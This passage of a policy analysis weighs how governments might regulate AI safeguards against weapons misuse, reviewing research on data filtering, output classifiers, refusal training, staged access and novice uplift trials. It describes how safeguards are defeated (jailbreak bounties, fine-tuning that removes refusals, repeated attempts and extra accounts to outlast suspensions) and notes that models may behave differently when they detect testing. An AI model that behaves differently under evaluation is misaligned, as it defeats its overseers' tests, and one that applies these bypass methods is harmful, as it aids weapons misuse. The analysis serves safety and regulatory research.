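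A rule therefore saves work when people apply it often. Suppose a rule on biology filters takes 100 days of expert work to write and one day to apply to each model, while a standard takes 10 days to write and 16 to apply. Both take 106 days in total for six models. The chairs of the EU Code expected their chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, so on these invented figures a rule would save little at first. It would save more as each provider released new models and as inspectors in other countries used the same text. If the agency had to rewrite the rule every year, much of the saving would disappear.

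Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. NIST's draft is long and detailed, but developers still decide what is "proportionate", so in Kaplow's terms it is closer to a complicated standard. "Verify the identity of every user" would be a simple rule. Simple rules tend to cover both too much and too little. This one would burden a student asking about photosynthesis and still admit a verified scientist with bad intentions.

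### Regulating plans, actions or results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulation by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. Technology-based regulation specifies how the company acts, performance-based regulation sets the results it must achieve, and management-based regulation requires it to plan. These types match fairly closely, in that order, the prescribed safeguard, the outcome-based duty and the process duty.

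Performance-based regulation suits cases where the government can easily measure the result or a good proxy for it. Technology-based regulation suits industries whose companies use similar methods that change slowly. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation, because companies know much more than the government about their own risks.

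Meat processing is one of their examples. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after the meat has shipped. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to identify the points where it could control contamination, set its own limits there and keep records. The department also set performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, but only as a supplement.

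Weapons misuse meets the conditions for management-based regulation at least as well. Attacks are rare, so a year without one reveals little about a company's safeguards. Many developers use refusal training and monitoring, but some publish their models' weights and all keep changing their methods. The theory therefore predicts process duties, which make up most of the EU Code and California's SB 53. It also helps explain why China has pass marks for offensive content, which is easier to judge than help with weapons.

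A duty to plan may not be enough for weapons safeguards, though. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities had still carried out at least some of the projects they identified. But using fewer chemicals can save a company money, whereas most weapons safeguards cost a developer money and turn away some legitimate customers. Coglianese and Lazer's analysis implies that in such cases governments should enforce both the planning and the implementation, as SB 53 does by requiring developers to write a framework and follow it.

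Even then, a company has reason to write the plan that costs it least, so the regulator must be able to judge the plan itself. Coglianese and Lazer warn that neither company nor inspector may know what an "appropriate" procedure is, and that vague wording makes it easier for companies to win over inspectors. Precise criteria would reduce both problems but take away the flexibility that makes this kind of regulation attractive. Some regulators have compromised by keeping the binding text general and putting specific criteria in non-binding guidance.

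### The argument applied to frontier AI

Jonas Schuett, who led GovAI's comments on the first NIST draft, also co-wrote *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The paper recommends that governments begin regulating the most advanced models with broad principles, for example that developers reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Regulators would watch closely how companies apply these principles, perhaps from permanent desks in the developers' offices, and would need the power to correct bad practices. More specific rules would follow as safety methods matured and regulators gained expertise.

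Schuett and colleagues think rules on reporting can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they need. They would make security requirements moderately specific, since national security experts can adapt what they know about protecting secrets, and keep requirements on preventing misuse and on training data abstract for now. For misuse, they suggest that standards bodies set objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and let developers choose the methods. The EU Code is similar, with precise reporting duties, fairly precise measures against theft and an open list of misuse safeguards.

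One assumption behind this advice is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Judging is easier in one way, because the company has to supply the evidence and the regulator can concentrate on finding gaps. But a regulator that doesn't know how to measure a biology filter cannot set a good pass mark for it, and will also struggle to decide whether a particular filter is adequate. In June 2026, GovAI found no agreed way of measuring such safeguards.

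Another assumption is that the few companies building these models can cope with legal uncertainty. They may be able to, but that does not help a foreign inspector, who works outside the company and has no power to correct its practices. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if adequate measures existed, if people outside the companies could improve them about as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a main aim. Legal certainty matters more when one country has to rely on another's inspection.

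Later work on verification supports this point. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors should be able to use its methods to verify a rule on large-scale AI if the rule can be written as measurable properties of the models, data and code. "Acceptable risk" is not such a property, but a score on an agreed test could be.

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) describes the opposite danger. Most automated compliance software treats every legal requirement as a yes-or-no condition. But a financial promotion can contain every required disclaimer and still mislead people, so the software either reports compliance with false confidence or ignores the broader principle. A similar program could confirm that an AI company has a filter, refusal training and identity checks even if its model still helps people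 make a toxin.

A regulator can also combine the two forms. The GovAI researchers, commenting on the NIST draft, advised NIST to leave its definition of covered models somewhat ambiguous but to list some models that were clearly covered and some, such as image-only models, that were clearly not. Inspectors would then have to argue only about unlisted models.

### What a 95 per cent refusal rate allows

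Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of harmful requests, which is also the refusal mark in the appendix to the Chinese standard. Two inspectors can count refusals and will usually agree. But a person who wants a dangerous answer can ask more than once. If each request has a 5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 requests fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The chance of getting at least one answer is

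1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

So nearly two in three people who made 20 attempts would get something from a model that passed.

The test also measures the rate imprecisely. If a model refuses 475 of 500 questions, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about two percentage points, even if the questions are a fair sample. At a true rate of 97 per cent, a person with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 46 per cent of the time, and at 93 per cent about 77 per cent. A model whose true rate was exactly 95 per cent would pass the test only slightly more than half the time. Two inspectors who drew their own questions would reach opposite verdicts on such a model about half the time, so they could not fully check even a numerical requirement near the pass mark. Using one shared list of questions would remove this disagreement, but a company that knew the list could train its model to refuse exactly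 those questions.

The 64 per cent figure depends on the attempts being independent, which real ones often are not:

- Some questions may be harder to get answered than others. If the model always refused half of the questions and answered the other half 10 per cent of the time, the average refusal rate would still be 95 per cent. A person who picked one question at random and repeated it 20 times would succeed about 44 per cent of the time.
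- The failures may all concern one subject. A model could refuse 475 questions on other topics and answer all 25 about nerve agents. It would pass, and a person interested in nerve agents would get an answer on the first try.
- People learn from refusals. If the chance of success rose by one percentage point with each attempt, from 5 to 24 per cent, the chance of at least one answer in 20 would be about 96 per cent.
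- The company may suspend the account. After five attempts the chance of success is only about 23 per cent, but someone with four accounts would have all 20 attempts again.

A refusal quota can rank two companies in the wrong order if only one of them suspends accounts. A model that refuses 98 per cent of requests but allows unlimited attempts gives a persistent user a 33 per cent chance of getting an answer in 20 tries, compared with 23 per cent for a model that refuses 95 per cent but suspends the account after five tries. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the refusal rate is a proxy that does not track the result well enough.

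The quota can overstate the danger too, because a single answer may be wrong or useless.

A stricter pass mark would help but would be much harder to verify. To keep the chance of getting any answer in 20 independent tries below 1 per cent, a model would have to refuse about 99.95 per cent of requests. An inspector would have to ask roughly 6,000 questions without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the model met that standard. The test questions might also be easier to refuse than those a skilled attacker would write.

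### What an inspector can see

The safeguards leave different kinds of evidence, so what an inspector can establish depends on their level of access. The table assumes the company keeps the model on its own servers. "Privileged model access" means the inspector can also test versions with the filters switched off or without refusal training.

| Safeguard | Public access only | Privileged model access | Company records |
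|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How often requests fail, but not why | How often the model refuses with no filter | How the company trained the model |
| Data filtering | Almost nothing | What the model knows, but not why | The data, the filter and what it removed |
| Staged access | Which functions the public gets | How the restricted version differs | Who got access, when and on what grounds |
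| Know-your-customer check | Whether the company asks for identification | Nothing more | Whom it accepted and rejected, and why |
| Output control | How often requests fail, but not why | What the filter adds to refusal training | What the filter blocked or missed, and the response |

An outside tester can easily probe a model's refusals and output filters, but can't easily tell which of the two blocked a request. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to each of two companies and gets 20 answers from each. Without the filters, the first company's model would have answered 50 and the second company's 400. The test results are identical, but if someone stole the weights, the second model would answer eight times as many of these requests as the first. An inspector who can switch off the filter would see the difference within a day. A public tester may not even be able to finish sending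 the 1,000 requests, because a company with good monitoring would suspend the account.

It is very hard to tell from outside whether a developer has filtered a model's training data. If a model fails to explain how to grow a pathogen, its training data may have lacked the information, but the model may also be refusing or not be very capable. Removing the refusal training helps rule out refusal. Even then, a model that gives the right answer may have had filtered data and inferred the answer from related fields. A wrong answer may mean only that the training set was small.

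Company records are better evidence, but checking samples of the data is not enough. If one document in a million is dangerous, a random sample of 4,000 documents, the minimum for the Chinese standard's hand check, has about a 0.4 per cent chance of including one. An inspector would need to sample around three million documents for a 95 per cent chance. It would take less work to run a few hundred known hazardous documents through the company's filter and count how many it removes.

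*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also notes that its methods can check a rule covering 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing. For weapons, the last few per cent may matter most, since a little further training on chosen material can restore a dangerous skill.

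Unlike most safeguards, identity checks can be tested just as well without access to the model, because they happen when a user opens an account. If the law allows it, an inspector can try to open an account with a false document. Privacy law may prevent a foreign authority from seeing the customer files that would show how well the company vets institutions.

### Whether a named measure is easier to check

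A clearly defined outcome can be easier to check than a named measure. Anyone with an account can test whether a model refuses 95 per cent of a published list of questions, whereas checking a data filter requires company records and an agreed definition of "hazardous".

Some measures need more frequent inspection than others. Coglianese and Lazer point out that inspectors may need to be present almost constantly to check routine practices, such as keeping surfaces clean, which companies may neglect once the inspector leaves. Occasional visits may be enough to confirm that a plant has installed refrigeration equipment. Filtering training data is more like installing refrigeration equipment, because the developer cannot change what a finished model has already learned from, although any further training would need another check. An output filter is more like cleaning. The company can loosen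 it in an afternoon if customers complain, so an inspector needs continuous logs or repeated tests.

Independent auditors could do some of this work and might see records that a company would not show a foreign government. But if the company chooses and pays them, they have a reason to be lenient. Coglianese and Lazer note that the regulator then has to judge both whether the company complied and whether the auditor should have caught a breach.

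### Whether named measures go out of date

The most common objection to named safeguards is that AI methods change faster than laws. Schuett and colleagues use refusal training as an example. Much of this work relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. By 2024, newer research suggested that changing how the model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better. A law that required the older method would have kept companies paying for it and given them less reason to look for a better one. Coglianese and Lazer report a similar effect in pollution control, where companies that have to install a particular device may neglect changes that would use fewer chemicals.

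The objection applies more strongly to requirements that name a technique than to those that name a safeguard's purpose. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues listed restricted access, safety training, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring as ways to prevent misuse. GovAI's August 2026 list of current practices contained the same broad categories. Two years is a short time, and a category can stay in use without working well, but a 2024 requirement to "control outputs" would not yet be obsolete. Keyword lists and pass marks probably become outdated much faster, because attackers find new wordings.

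Outcome-based duties stay current because what they require can change, as with the EU Code's reference to the state of the art. But this means a company cannot be sure that last year's approval still holds.

A government can also revise its rules on a schedule. In *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen describe a "rolling-rule regime" for pollution in which local groups set their own targets and report what they achieved. Regulators periodically use those reports to reset the minimum standards. This lets regulators learn from the companies' experiments while inspectors still have a fixed text to apply. The reports that signatories send to the AI Office could be used in the same way.

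Revising the rules regularly repeats the cost of writing them, which Kaplow expects to be high. With only a few companies to inspect, the cost per inspection would be high too. Regular revision would also complicate inspections across borders if countries updated their lists at different times. Inspectors would have to agree on which edition applied when a company released its model, so each edition would need a date and a stated period of validity.

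## Experiments on whether the named safeguards work

An inspector who confirms that a company uses a named safeguard has learned little unless the safeguard reduces misuse. Researchers cannot test this directly on people who intend to cause harm, so they use indirect tests, such as asking models exam questions about virology or paying testers to seek answers that a model should withhold. Testers have found ways past every safeguard they have tested seriously, so the useful results show how much harder each one makes misuse.

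### Data filtering

To measure the effect of a filter, researchers need models that differ only in their training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the strict version, the team discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training data. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked some flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

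The team then tested the models on public questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so O'Brien and colleagues used stricter versions. When the models could not compare the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

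The filter's effect also lasted fairly well. The filtered models still resisted learning the missing subjects when trained further on 305 million tokens of text about them. Safeguards that developers add after the main training failed more than ten times sooner. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous topics.

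But 305 million tokens is not much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to do a little further training could afford more, but they expect the text to be the obstacle. The harmless biology text came from a larger collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 in total, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

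Protein models don't face that obstacle. They learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text, and developers usually publish their weights. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained such models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the data. Making the models bigger normally improves their predictions of how a mutation affects a protein. The filtered models kept 99 per cent of this improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent for viral ones.

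The missing sequences are public, however, and further training on them restored almost all the lost performance at every model size. This cost less than $80 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect much larger models better. The team trained each model only once and tested predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The result still matters for rules on specialised biology models, because their developers have preferred filtering to other safeguards. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants.

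A filter can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods by trying to keep models from learning medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Document filtering left their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. Token filtering left it only as good as one trained with a seven-thousandth, and slightly reduced its knowledge of general biology.

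Rathi and Radford found document filtering much less durable than O'Brien and colleagues had. Undoing it took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, while undoing token filtering took 13 times as many. The two teams used different models and compared filtering with different methods, but some of the gap may also be due to the effort Rathi and Radford put into adjusting the further training of each model so that it recovered as fast as possible. *DETER* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which stronger further training substantially reduced the durability that earlier papers had reported. A rule that required a filter to survive a certain amount of further training would have to specify how skilled the people doing the training should be.

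Rule-writers would also have to decide whether to require filtering itself or the result it is meant to achieve. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers dangerous knowledge into one part of the model during training and then deletes that part. In an experiment that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method preserved more useful knowledge than filtering did. A company that used it instead of filtering would break a rule to "exclude sensitive data", even if its model contained less knowledge about weapons than a competitor's.

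### Output control

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of output control. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its original system. Researchers wrote a "constitution" that sets out which content is harmful and which is allowed, then used it to generate artificial examples for training two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as it is produced. The system made the model about 23 per cent more expensive to run and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, which made it less practical to use.

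*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three successor systems with an older one of the original type. Testers in a bounty programme tried to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. The team counted a serious failure when a single method of attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

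| System | Serious failures and attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
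| Newest system: a check on the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the fall in cost. The original 2025 system added 23 per cent to the cost of running a model, while the newest adds less than 1 per cent. Rule-writers could therefore no longer exempt companies on the grounds that filters are too expensive.

The newest system refused 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with 0.073 per cent for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system. That is a smaller fall than the one they report, which starts from the original system's 0.38 per cent. One refusal in 2,000 requests is few overall, but scientists may be refused more often than other users. When used alone, the check on internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

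The evidence that the newest system is safer than the older one is weaker. At the older system's failure rate, testers would have found on average between three and four serious failures in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The result could therefore be partly luck. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence for the newer designs is stronger when all three are counted together, with 8 failures in almost a million attempts.

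For an attacker, the time needed matters more than the failure rate. The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest system and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find, less than a working week. No attack on that system got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. No attack on the two-stage system in the table's third row did so during the bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later succeeded with considerable effort and automated tools.

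A successful attack may also produce worse answers. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent normally but 32 and 49 per cent under two attacks that had worked against the older system. A count of successful attacks may therefore overstate how much help an attacker gets, though some attacks worsen the answers less than others.

Anthropic built the system, set the questions and decided what counted as a serious failure, so independent tests would be valuable. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports tests of a much simpler filter on other companies' models. The filter is a small classifier that reads only the user's request and was trained on just 600 examples, half of them requests to design toxins. It cut failures on a set of 631 prompts to 0.5 per cent or less in all 32 models tested. This suggests that a company without Anthropic's resources could add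 a useful filter, but a fixed set of prompts is a much easier test than an attack by someone who keeps adapting to the filter.

### Refusal training

Refusal training is the most widespread of the five safeguards, but recent experiments give little reason to rely on it alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models' safeguards "failed to meaningfully impede" novices doing biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. An outright refusal was often less effective than a plausible but wrong answer. The result does not separate refusal training from the models' other safeguards, and the novices worked on computers, not in a laboratory.

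The evidence is clearer for models with published weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that the safeguards developers add after the main training, including refusal training, usually stop working within a few hundred steps of further training. The RAND team also removed refusal safeguards from open models. For this reason, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) advise developers of open models to do extra testing before release in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

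Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous the model could become if misused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at harmful biology and cyberattack tasks. The model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" level of risk. OpenAI cited this as one reason for going ahead with the release. It assumed that users would remove the model's refusal training, so the test in effect gave that safeguard no value. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result applies only to a model of that strength.

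Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so refusal rates may be misleading for models on a company's own servers. A model could refuse 98 per cent of an inspector's questions but a smaller share of the same questions from the public. That would weaken refusal quotas such as China's, even if every inspector got the same score.

### Staged access and identity checks

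No controlled experiment appears to have measured whether staged access or identity checks reduce misuse of AI models. Bengio and colleagues list customer screening among the measures that could help society resist biological attacks, but find little concrete evidence that most such measures work against AI risks.

The closest experiment concerns the technology behind staged access. A company that wants to give virologists a more capable model than the public gets would normally have to train two models, which is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model with removable modules. During training, the researchers directed what the model learned from texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into a separate module for each subject. A company could then switch on the virology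 module for approved researchers and leave it off for everyone else.

Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module in a model with 800 million parameters removed about as much knowledge of a subject as leaving that subject out of the training data, and largely spared other subjects. The method took one training run, while filtering would have taken five. The loss of the switched-off subject grew as they scaled the method up to 5 billion parameters. With a module off, the model also resisted further training about as well as a filtered one, but they used only about half a million tokens for that test, while O'Brien and colleagues had used about 600 times as many.

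Removable modules could also make inspection easier. An inspector usually cannot tell how much a data filter achieved, because the company has no unfiltered copy of the model for comparison. With modules, the inspector could run the same test with the virology module on and off.

The experiment involved no users. It shows that a company could withhold virology knowledge from people it has not approved, but the company could still approve the wrong people. Withholding knowledge also doesn't help where the dangerous skill is hard to separate from an ordinary one, as in much of computer programming.

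Researchers could test identity checks without risking any harm. With an AI company's agreement, a team could submit a hundred applications with false identities or invented institutions, alongside a hundred from real scientists. The team could then count how many impostors the company admitted and how many scientists it turned away. This test would not measure whether the checks deterred anyone from applying, or whether an attacker used another company's model instead.

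### Layers of safeguards

Because each safeguard sometimes fails, most guidance recommends using several. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who recommend layers rarely say how much protection each one adds. Suppose an output filter lets through 5 per cent of dangerous requests and refusal training lets through 10 per cent. If the two fail independently, only 0.5 per cent of dangerous requests get past both. But if every request that gets past the filter also gets past refusal training, 5 per cent get past both, and refusal training adds no protection beyond the filter.

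Cunningham and colleagues measured how much the failures of two kinds of check overlap: text classifiers, which read the conversation, and *probes*, which read the model's internal activity as it writes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe's scores matched a text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only a little. A company with three similar filters may therefore be hardly safer than a company with one, although an inspector counting layers would rate it higher.

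Layered safeguards can also cover different weaknesses. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use hazardous information if they were given a document containing it. Circuit breaking largely prevented this but broke down under further training, which the filtered models resisted. Models with both safeguards did best across attacks tested one at a time, but no combination withstood an attack that exploited both weaknesses together.

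Sometimes one safeguard weakens another. Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of models' training data, then trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. Token-filtered models refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training. Document-filtered models refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which would make them of little use to the public. Two companies could therefore follow the same rule requiring data filtering and refusal training and end up with very different products.

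### What a rule-writer could name

The evidence is strongest for output control on models that a company runs on its own servers. The newer filters cost little to run, refuse few requests and slow misuse, so a rule could reasonably require one. But the rule should not set a maximum failure rate, because an inspector would need about 160,000 attempts without a serious failure to be 95 per cent confident that a new filter fails less often than Anthropic's older one. A requirement that testers of a stated skill fail to get past the filter within a stated number of hours would be much easier to check and closer to what an attacker faces.

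There is also enough evidence to name data filtering, particularly for general-purpose models whose weights a company intends to publish. Several teams have found that it removes knowledge with little loss of other abilities, and that the effect grows with the size of the model. But they used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. O'Brien and colleagues also found in 2025 that the companies that filter their data had published few details about their methods. A rule should therefore list the subjects to exclude and require the company to show what knowledge filtering has removed from its model. For protein models, filtering can be undone too cheaply to be the main safeguard, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or to the data that people would use to retrain them.

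A rule naming refusal training as a safeguard would change little, since the leading companies already use it. A rule on how much credit a company gets for using it would be more useful. Such a rule could require a company that plans to publish a model's weights to show that the model is safe without refusal training, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

Rule-writers who required staged access or identity checks would be relying on plausible reasoning, not evidence. NIST expects basic checks to keep out many unsophisticated attackers, but nobody seems to have measured how many. A government that named these safeguards in a rule anyway could require companies to record how many applicants they rejected and why, and how often approved users later misused the model, so that it had some evidence when it next revised the rule.

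## Experiments on measuring the outcome

An inspector can check whether a developer has met an outcome-based duty only if someone can measure the risk that remains after safeguards. Measuring it directly would mean letting people try to make a weapon. Researchers have instead tested whether models help novices with harmless laboratory work, asked experts to rate attack plans that nobody will carry out, and counted how often models refuse to answer dangerous questions.

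### A laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. Participants had no teacher and had to pick their materials from a stock list that included useless ones. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The scorers did not know which group each participant was in.

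Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). There were too few successes for the comparison to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They estimate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of a participant's odds of success.

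The separate tasks were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models lowering the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

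Two inspectors with all the data could still disagree. The advantage in cell culture just misses the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance if they count everyone (P = 0.059), but meets it if they count only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions (P = 0.025). The team had registered its plans in advance, which limits this sort of choice, but after the study ended, and before learning who was in which group, it cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original.

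The wording of a rule would matter even more. If a regulator allowed the release of any model for which a trial finds "no statistically significant uplift", these models would pass on the main measure, partly because so few people in either group succeeded. A company could also pass with a trial of ten people, which would cost less. If the rule instead required a company to show that its model does not double a novice's chance of success, these models would fail, because the trial's interval reaches 2.62.

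The second wording makes the company responsible for reducing the uncertainty, which would take a large trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A less demanding option is to act on partial evidence. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes triggers based on such evidence, so that mistakes are more likely to be on the side of caution.

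### What the trial can tell a regulator about a newer model

Some of the results should stay useful. Later trials can use the success rate of the group without AI as a rough baseline, and the records of each step show where novices get stuck. In the transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. A regulator could check whether a new model still makes those mistakes, which is much quicker than running a trial. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology already make far fewer errors in sequence analysis.

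The overall estimate is much harder to carry over, and benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models, do not solve this problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Lab, tested two of the models that participants could use on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. o4-mini found 45.1 per cent of the mistakes and Claude Sonnet 4 found 44.6 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for human experts. Yet novices who could consult such models did not complete the core tasks more often than those who could not. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices cannot always tell a wrong answer from a right one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a model with twice the score gives twice as much help. To learn how scores relate to uplift,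 it would need trials of several models of different strength, and those models would be out of date by the time the results were ready.

Developers have since had to judge newer models without a comparable public trial. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of these judgements. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, while Google DeepMind places Gemini 3.1 Pro below the company's critical level. Each company applied its own threshold, so these judgements do not show which model is the most dangerous.

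The trial also did not measure the risk that remains after safeguards, which is what an outcome-based duty limits. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result concerns how much they can help a novice without output filters. A regulator would want another group to use the model as the company sells it. The models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had safeguards, but that study involved no laboratory work. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and warn against treating their result as a worst case.

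### Attack plans rated by experts

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), written by a team mostly from Amazon, proposes a threshold for *material uplift*. It defines who counts as a non-expert, what an attack plan has to cover and how much better a plan must be for the difference to count as material. The team then tested a model before its release. The 527 participants wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some with the model and some with only a search engine. One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model's help on the second. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model scored each stage.

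An improvement on any score counts as material only if it is statistically significant, amounts to at least a tenth of the scale, and appears both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one. Only radiological weapons showed such an improvement. The company then added training against the problem, updated its content filter and tested again, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is close to how an outcome-based duty should work, because the developer can choose the remedy but must show a result.

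The finding also shows a weakness in writing guidance by type of weapon. NIST has no appendix on radiological weapons, and TC260's 2024 framework does not mention them, so a developer who relied on either for specific advice would have found little about the one danger this test confirmed.

Two inspectors could repeat the arithmetic and get the same answer, but they might not accept the thresholds. Among the likely disputes are:

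- **Whether both kinds of help must appear.** With the model's help, people improved the operational side of existing chemical plans by nearly enough to count, but the model gave no such help with the science. An inspector who worried about attackers who already have a plan might require safeguards for chemical weapons too.
- **Whether the secondary criteria measure danger.** The model had to give expert-level instruction in at least 10 per cent of cases and technical instruction in at least 70 per cent. It passed both marks for all four types of weapon, including the three with no material uplift. Gupta and colleagues chose the marks in discussion with experts.
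- **How many scores to test.** The framework uses a standard correction that makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. If a company tests 20 scores, each has to meet a 0.25 per cent standard instead of 5 per cent. Adding scores that have little to do with the danger would make uplift harder to find.

A larger problem, which no choice of threshold would solve, is that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' scores are opinions about what would happen. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that good written advice can fail in the lab, in which case a model might improve a plan without improving anyone's chance of carrying it out. The scores could also understate a model's effect, because the participants had at most two days and an attacker could take months.

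Inspectors would also find the study hard to repeat. The company vetted more than 2,000 people to find its participants and needed dozens of experts to score the plans. A government might manage this for one model a year, or more often if AI gave the first scores and experts checked them, as Gupta and colleagues suggest.

### A standard for reporting

If inspectors cannot repeat a test, they depend on what the company writes about it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its items include whether a report states the number of questions, the exact version of the model and which safety measures were active during the test. The last item matters because a company can make a model look safe by testing it only with safeguards on, which does not show what would happen if someone got past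 them.

Most items on the checklist are easy to verify. Two inspectors of the same report would agree on whether it gives the number of questions, though they might disagree on whether it describes the methods for drawing out the model's abilities "in sufficient detail". A few items could help with judging the outcome itself. A report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and how long the company had to interpret the results before release. A company that had named a score in advance would have trouble dismissing it afterwards.

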